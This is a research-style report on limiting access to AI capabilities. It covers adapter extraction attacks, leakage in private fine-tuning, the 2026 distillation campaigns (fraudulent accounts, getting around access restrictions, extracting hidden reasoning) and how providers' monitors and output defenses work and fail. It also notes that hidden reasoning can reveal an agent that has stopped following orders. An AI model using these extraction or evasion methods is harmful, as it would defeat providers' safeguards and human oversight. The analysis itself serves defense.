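*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a finer control based on the principle of least privilege. It defines privilege as the amount of a model's internal computation that a request can use. A monitor gathers information about the request, an allocator chooses a setting, and an enforcer applies that setting inside the model.

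The enforcer relies on rewriting a weight matrix *W* as the product of two matrices, *B* and *A*. LoRA uses such a product for a small correction, whereas here it replaces the original matrix. At setting *g*, the model uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

*W*(*g*) = *b*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>g</sub>*a*<sub>g</sub>

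Here *b*<sub>1</sub> is the first column of *B* and *a*<sub>1</sub> is the first row of *A*. A higher setting includes every term used at a lower setting and adds more. The stored weights don't change, so the provider can restore full capacity for the next request. Reducing an ordinary model's capacity this way badly degrades its performance, so Rauba and colleagues first train the model to work at full capacity and at randomly chosen lower settings.

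In a 1-billion-parameter model, lowering the setting reduced accuracy at checking whether brackets were balanced, especially on the hardest examples. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the team found parts whose capacity they could reduce to lower exam scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, while scores in other subjects held up. These results show that selective control is possible in small models and for school subjects, but they do not show that it would contain a dangerous capability.

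The allocator in these experiments received only the prompt. One of its policies raised the setting whenever the model was uncertain, which saves capacity on easy requests. In an access system, that policy would need a firm limit based on the user's permissions. Otherwise, it could allocate more capacity to a question about a restricted subject just because the question was difficult.

Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated queries can't recover a suppressed capability unless the provider raises the setting. In their impact statement, they are more cautious and accept that clever prompting or further fine-tuning might recover it. The cautious position is easier to defend because, although a lower setting shrinks what the model can compute, nothing guarantees that all the restricted knowledge was in the part removed. Vanagas and colleagues got mixed results with a similar system, which is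 also a reason for caution.

The design works only if the provider controls how the model runs. Anyone who held the weights could choose the highest setting, so the design offers no protection in an open-weight release.

### Copying an adapter from its answers

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, tested how well an outsider could copy a hosted adapter. They made five classifiers by fitting LoRA adapters to a public image model. The attacker knew the category names but had none of the training pictures. The attacker could send each classifier 10,000 queries, using computer-generated pictures, and see the probability it gave each category.

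The attacker then trained a new adapter on either the same public model or a different one. Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. The table gives accuracy for the more selective of their two attacks, with the success rate in parentheses.

| Task | Original | Copy on the same base | Copy on a different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1% | 73.2% (83.1%) | 50.1% (56.9%) |
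| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 89.3% (94.5%) | 65.0% (68.8%) |
| Types of room | 85.5% | 82.6% (96.6%) | 65.1% (76.1%) |
| Dishes | 91.1% | 80.6% (88.5%) | 44.5% (48.9%) |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% (88.6%) | 61.2% (62.0%) |

The 96.6% figure in the abstract comes from a copy on the same base, although the abstract's wording suggests that it also applies to different bases. The best result on a different base was 76.1%.

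Sharing the base seems to matter more than the new attack. An older method that sent real photographs reached success rates of 77–93% on the same base but only 8–49% on the other. The comparison is imperfect because the second base was trained on fewer pictures and may simply have been a weaker starting point.

If the same pattern holds for language models, a developer who publishes the base model and hosts only the modules gives copiers a considerable advantage. Hosting the base too would force copiers to start from a different model, but that protection would shrink as public models improve, since a good substitute base might make up for the mismatch.

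In their main results, Wang and colleagues don't compare their copies with a model trained on the same generated pictures, labeled with the category names used to make them, without querying the original. This comparison is important because public image models have already learned a lot about flowers and kitchens, so some of the copies' accuracy may not come from the adapter. Wang and colleagues also suggest that adapters' small size makes them easier to copy, but all their target models used adapters, so the experiments can't test this.

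Hiding the probabilities gave only limited protection. When the bird classifier returned only a category name, the simpler attack's accuracy on the same base fell from 75.4% to 67.0%. On a different base, returning only names lowered accuracy for some tasks and slightly raised it for others.

Wang and colleagues also tried a preliminary defense in which they trained two adapters to be accurate while giving probabilities as different as possible, then picked one at random to answer each query. In the bird test, this cut the older attack's accuracy on the same base from 70.9% to 20.8%. Their own selective attack lost less than 10% in accuracy, so the copy still classified roughly two-thirds of the birds correctly. The defense may therefore stop careless copiers but not capable ones. It could also annoy honest customers, who might get different answers to the same question.

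### Adapters exposed during private training

Sometimes one organization owns an adapter and another owns the data to train it on. A software company might want to train its adapter on a hospital's records. Private fine-tuning protocols let it do this without seeing the records. In *VeilTune* (November 2026), Xie, Zhou and colleagues found that three of these protocols reveal enough for the data owner to copy the adapter.

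The protocols SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning give the data owner some results of each training step. SAP gives it the model's internal representations of the text, and the other two give it only the model's scores for each possible answer. The data owner also knows the public base model and the adapter's size and position, and has some public text on the same subject. The data owner follows the protocol throughout, so the company would not see any violation.

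Xie and colleagues tested this on text classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, an older language model. With SAP, a single training step on 32 examples produced a copy that agreed with the company's adapter on 99.2% of film reviews. With scores alone, agreement was about 94%, but the data owner usually had to submit extra public sentences to get a useful copy.

A useful baseline for those percentages is a classifier that the data owner trains on its own examples without joining any protocol. On the three easier tasks, such a classifier agreed with the company's adapter on up to 92.2% of inputs, while the better attack on each protocol reached at least 93.9%. In some cases, therefore, the protocol revealed very little that the data owner couldn't have learned alone. The difference was larger on the hardest task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the data owner's classifier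 reached at most 72.4% agreement, compared with 82.9–93.0% for the copies.

Their replacement, VeilTune, uses secure multi-party computation, which splits every number into two random-looking shares that reveal nothing on their own. The company and the data owner do all the training on these shares, and only the company receives the finished adapter. The data owner therefore learns nothing about the adapter during training, and the company learns only what the finished adapter reveals about the records.

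This protection assumes that both sides follow the protocol and that an independent party supplies random numbers without colluding with either. It also covers only training, so if the company later lets the hospital query the finished adapter, the hospital can try to copy it as any other customer could.

VeilTune's accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training, but it required far more computing resources. Training on only 32 labeled film reviews took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of communication for each side over a fast local network, and nearly 28 hours over a slower long-distance connection. Longer texts from the review site Yelp needed 20.5 terabytes. VeilTune still used less time and communication than SecP-Tuning, which took 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes for the film reviews in tests on its designers' own hardware. Training a broad module for a modern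 language model this way would involve vastly more text and a much larger neural network, and nobody has shown that it is practical.

### From classifiers to language models

Classifiers are unusually easy to copy. The room classifier in the StolenLoRA experiments had 67 possible answers, all known to the attacker, so 10,000 queries allowed about 149 pictures for each. A virology module has no such list, and an attacker may learn nothing about one virus from the module's answer about another. Similarly, in the experiments with Tiered Language Models, learning facts about half of the invented people did not help with the other half.

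The image adapters also had less to add. Their base model could already recognize shapes, colors and textures, so a copy mainly had to learn how to sort them. A language module that puts familiar knowledge into a required format may be similarly easy to copy. A module that holds knowledge missing from the base model is harder to copy, because the copy has to learn that knowledge from the module's answers.

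On the other hand, a written answer can contain far more information than a category name. It might include dozens of facts or a complete worked solution. The figure of 10,000 queries is therefore a poor estimate of how many it would take to copy a language module, and could be too high or too low.

In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how the form of a service's answers affects what they reveal about its model. The services add a private adapter, or a similar small modification, to a public base model. Someone who runs their own copy of the base model can send the same input to it and to the service, then compare the outputs. When services returned detailed scores, this comparison correctly identified the type of modification for 21 of 24 services in one test. It also often revealed whether two services used the same private version, although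 that test covered only five services.

The same methods did little better than chance with category names alone or with freely written text. Knowing the type of modification didn't reduce the number of queries needed to copy it. A copy built from that knowledge reached 35.6% accuracy. Ordinary distillation followed by conversion into an adapter reached 51.7%, but took about four and a half times as much training.

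A service that returns only text can hide much of how its adapter is built, but it may not protect the capability, because distillation can work from text alone. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six ways of copying language models through text, using 100 to 10,000 queries. In this comparison, the teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the student an 8-billion-parameter one. The best attack depended on whether the paper measured the student's ability or its resemblance to the teacher.

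Liu and colleagues also tested ten defenses. Some detect suspicious patterns in the queries, and others alter the answers to make them less useful for training a copy. A third group helps the provider recognize a copy afterwards, for example by hiding a statistical signal in the answers. How well the defenses worked depended on the attack. An attacker could weaken the hidden signal by rewriting the answers before training on them, but this could also make the copy less capable.

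Recognizing a copy may help a company in court, but it doesn't take the capability away from whoever made the copy. For a module that could help someone make a pathogen, the provider needs to prevent or at least slow the copying. The benchmark doesn't show how feasible that is, because the student was already a capable general model and the tests covered subjects such as mathematics and everyday reasoning. They did not measure how quickly a student could acquire a sensitive capability it lacked.

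### Users who can query only the base

In both the StolenLoRA and the VeilTune experiments, the attacker received results from the adapter they wanted to copy, so neither is evidence that a user can rebuild a module by querying the base model alone.

To copy the module, an unapproved user would need an approved customer's help, a stolen account or a product built on the module. Limiting the number of approved users only partly prevents this. If 75 people in one organization shared 10,000 queries, each would send about 133, which might look normal for someone who uses a model every day. Rules against passing raw output to clients address the problem more directly, but they depend on the approved firm obeying them.

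The separation between tiers is weaker when they differ only in their safeguards. Ordinary and Daybreak Red customers can both query GPT-6.2 Astra, and the published difference is that Daybreak Red customers get fewer refusals. Ordinary customers are therefore probably using a model that has the restricted capability, and anyone who gets past its refusals could start collecting the answers. Least-privilege models may have a milder form of this weakness if a low setting leaves some of the restricted knowledge accessible.

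A provider can check whether the lower tier's model still has a restricted capability by turning off its refusals in a private test and asking it restricted questions. Good answers would mean that it does, and that only the safeguards are keeping users from the capability. Poor answers would be encouraging but not conclusive, because better prompts might still bring the capability out.

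## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In controlled experiments, outsiders have copied small hosted adapters from the adapters' outputs. During 2026, AI companies and the US government reported that rival companies were distilling whole commercial models on a far larger scale, through accounts that broke the providers' rules. The reported targets were general models such as Claude and GPT, not separate capability modules, but the campaigns are still real-world evidence of what happens when a provider tries to deny some users a capability that other customers can query.

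### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they did this mainly to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had no legitimate way to become customers.

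Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The post includes none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these matches. It gives the most detail on MiniMax, because Anthropic discovered that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

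OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

In September, Anthropic published a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covering activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic accuses seven companies based in China of distillation in the report. The count for Alibaba alone, given in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, was about nine times the February total for all three companies.

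The same month, the National Security Agency, the cyber-defense agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign with a narrower target, the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Users see only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the full version "protected reasoning" and says it can contain information missing from the final answer. The operators got models to reproduce this text in visible form without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

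Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the campaign on July 28. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and wasn't sure that all the activity was connected.

| Company accused | Source of the accusation | Published count |
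|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot, for part of the activity | OpenAI, September | 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25 |

The last row counts attempts to extract reasoning, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. In November, it repeated its accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot and said it would soon describe another campaign.

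Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when it told reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that its web training data could include text written by other AI models, but it did not address Claude.

### How much did distillation contribute?

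An exchange is one request and its answer. A count of exchanges shows how much material someone collected, but not whether they trained a model on it or how much the model improved.

*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the fullest public case that the gains were large. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of Ai2 that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1 on example answers. CNAS concludes that each company's share of the Claude data would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude."

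That conclusion is too strong. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much data as R1's fine-tuning set, or about one order of magnitude more, but the split was far from equal. If exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's 150,000 contained only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset, while MiniMax's contained at least 118 billion. The comparison is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

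CNAS also argues that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would not make this effort if it didn't help them. This is good evidence that they expected a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was. CNAS accepts that nobody outside the companies can measure it directly. Measuring it would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the companies' models nor their data.

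Test scores don't settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones at software engineering than at abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if practical skills are easier to copy, but so could a decision to focus limited computing power on skills that customers will pay for.

The three US agencies go further than CNAS and call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but neither can show how well the models would have performed without the data.

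Some details in the advisory also need correcting. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither model was available by mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January of that year. DeepSeek kept updating V3 afterwards, so the error may be in the dates rather than the models. The advisory includes gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download and run.

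These problems don't rule out that the campaigns happened. Several companies say they observed them independently, and Anthropic's account of MiniMax is specific. The evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence that distillation explains most of their progress.

### What a student learns from outputs

Distillation can transfer a capability without transferring weights because the student model learns from examples of the teacher model using that capability. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable. If thousands of answers show how to trace a software fault to its cause, the student can learn the general approach and apply it to new faults. The two models can differ in size and design, and their weights need not be similar.

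Visible reasoning is valuable because final answers leave out many of the steps. Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured its value by training student models on either full reasoning or the summaries that customers see. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives Anthropic's result for student models trained on text from Claude Opus 4.8. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's results.

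OpenAI's teacher model was an Astra-class model doing programming and defensive security work. Both students started from the same model. After distillation, OpenAI gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning, then tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and on another security test.

| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
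|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, programming (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI's scores in the table come from the tests that let the students reason at the greatest length, up to about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the ExploitBench result after reinforcement learning was reversed, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the one trained on full reasoning scoring 13.6%. Training on full reasoning therefore seems to help mainly when the student can also reason at length.

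The comparison shows how much full reasoning adds over summaries. Measuring the total gain from distillation would require the students' scores before they learned anything from the teacher. Reinforcement learning raised the SEC-bench Pro score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, a much bigger gain than full reasoning gave. Someone with the computing power and suitable practice problems can make up for much of the missing reasoning.

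Student models may learn partly by copying their teacher's style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang, who found that this imitation accounts for much of the improvement in distilled models' reasoning. A habit of setting out a problem in steps could help in many subjects, but it wouldn't supply a laboratory result that the student has never seen.

A stronger model's outputs can help train a student model in ways other than imitation. CNAS describes companies using a stronger model to clean training data and to grade a student's attempts at hard problems. The grader's knowledge can improve the student even if the student never sees a full answer. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for grading.

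### Safeguards may not carry over

The provider of a hosted model can run separate programs that screen requests and responses, and can close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A student model trained on the hosted model's answers doesn't inherit these safeguards. It can learn the hosted model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests only if the training examples include refusals, and someone collecting useful answers has little reason to keep them.

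Anthropic said in February that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original models' safeguards. In October, it said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had released such models without safeguards to match their abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of the same outcome. But a company can train its distilled model to refuse requests, so a released model's weak safeguards may reflect its developer's choices as much as the distillation.

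Distillation matters most for restricted access in cybersecurity, because OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve some cyber capabilities for vetted customers. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the Z.AI brand, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. 日本時事新聞 also reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at producing attack code. That improvement is consistent with successful distillation, but better training by Zhipu itself could also have produced it.

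### What this means for a withheld module

Attackers can't distill a capability by querying a base model that lacks it, so they would need an account with permission to use the module. The account's owner may collect the outputs, share the login or have obtained approval by fraud.

The 2026 campaigns show that banning access doesn't reliably prevent it. The accused companies were barred from Claude, yet by Anthropic's count they used it millions of times. They might have had much less success against a vetted program, which is harder to enter than an ordinary paid service. Anthropic's threat report says that only one of its misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case may concern Fable, which is on general sale, because the US agencies say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5. The case therefore doesn't prove that anyone distilled the restricted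 Mythos model.

OpenAI's experiment raises a different problem for vetted access. The teacher did only defensive work, but the student trained on its full reasoning scored better on a test of exploiting flaws than the one trained on summaries. OpenAI concludes that large amounts of full reasoning from permitted tasks can teach skills beyond those tasks. So a provider can't assume that copying a module that answers only defensive questions will produce a model that is good only at defense.

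The large exchange counts are a poor guide to how much output someone would need to copy a module, because the campaigns sought broad improvements in coding and reasoning rather than a single capability. The Frontier Model Forum says the result of distillation depends on both the number of outputs and the computing power available for training. No one has published a figure for how many outputs it would take to copy a specialist language module.

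### Identity checks, monitoring and shared warnings

Providers' first response has been to tighten identity checks. Anthropic strengthened them for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which it said people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI now requires companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models, but not if they only build the models into their own products. These checks delay honest applicants, and no provider has published a measurement of how much distillation they prevent.

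Providers monitor for coordinated activity across accounts. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defenses, points out that a provider can't distinguish a single distillation query from an honest one. Anthropic agrees that one prompt can look harmless, so it looks for huge volumes of similar requests aimed at a narrow set of skills. Through such monitoring, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Anthropic has closed tens of thousands in all, some within two hours of an attack. These figures don't show how much material the operators obtained before providers acted.

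Monitoring by subject would work less well for a module, because honest use of a module is also narrow. A security firm may send thousands of similar questions about software flaws in a week, which would look suspicious on an ordinary account. A provider would have to learn what is normal for each approved customer, which would mean keeping and examining more of the customer's confidential work.

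Companies also share warnings. Anthropic gives technical signs of distillation to other labs, cloud companies and governments, and OpenAI passed details of the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum. The US agencies recommend comparing records across providers, but CNAS explains that privacy commitments make this difficult. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't share their inputs or outputs with model developers. Weakening that promise would help detect distillation but reduce every customer's privacy, including that of hospitals and banks that chose the service because of the promise.

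Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing what would have been trillions of tokens of traffic. It warns that distillers can move to a less protected model, so a company that pays for strong defenses may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Hiding the reasoning

The largest measured improvements come from protecting reasoning. Anthropic reported in October that early evidence showed a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers harvested. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company more precisely, as saying that the number of extracted "reasoning tokens" had fallen by that amount. Distillers can still collect answers and summaries, and Anthropic's own student model scored 71.8% after learning from summaries, so the capability that a student gains may not fall by as much as the amount of reasoning extracted.

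OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on November 20. In its tests, AI attackers had only the information available to an outside customer and could adapt to the target's responses. Their average success at extracting the reasoning behind an earlier answer was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and its defenses changed, so the test can't show how much each contributed. Real attackers may also find methods that the test attackers didn't.

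Both companies now restrict what developers can do with a conversation's history, which burdens honest developers too. If a developer shortens or edits earlier messages, as many programs do to save money, newer OpenAI models discard the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can lower the quality of its answers. OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening conversations without this loss.

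Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A customer sending 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to about 100 blocked. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block, so this customer would also pay for those blocked requests. OpenAI's document gives no figure for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

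Hiding a model's reasoning also makes AI agents harder to supervise. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026), a software developer, argues that the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Without it, a user may discover the problem only after the agent has done damage. This objection is especially strong for security modules, whose users may let agents work on critical systems. Providers could show full reasoning only to vetted customers, but those are the customers whose accounts give access to the module.

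### Making outputs less useful for training

Researchers are also trying to alter outputs so that people can use them but models trained on them learn little. One method, antidistillation sampling, makes the teacher model favor words that a stand-in student model would learn badly from. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested it in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems. At moderate strength, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also reduced the teacher's by about 20%, a loss few customers would accept.

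Even that protection was weaker than it looked. Libon and colleagues found that cleaning the collected text significantly improved the student's accuracy. The cleaning was simple, and anyone could do it on their own computer without further queries. Most earlier tests had assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answers unchanged. *DistillGuard* used this simple attacker and still found that most of its nine defense configurations gave limited protection.

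Rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has finished may affect honest users less. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning while keeping the answer correct. It reports that this strongly hindered distillation, while the teacher's performance did not fall and sometimes improved. The rewriting can also leave a hidden mark that identifies a student trained on the text, with almost no false alarms.

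*Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes changing the style of the output only for users whom the provider judges illegitimate. The US agencies likewise recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. But an honest customer whom the provider suspects by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing why. Approved specialists are especially likely to raise suspicion because their work is narrow and repetitive. In a cybersecurity or medical module, a subtly altered answer could leave a flaw unpatched or mislead a researcher. Refusing the request openly would at least let the customer appeal.
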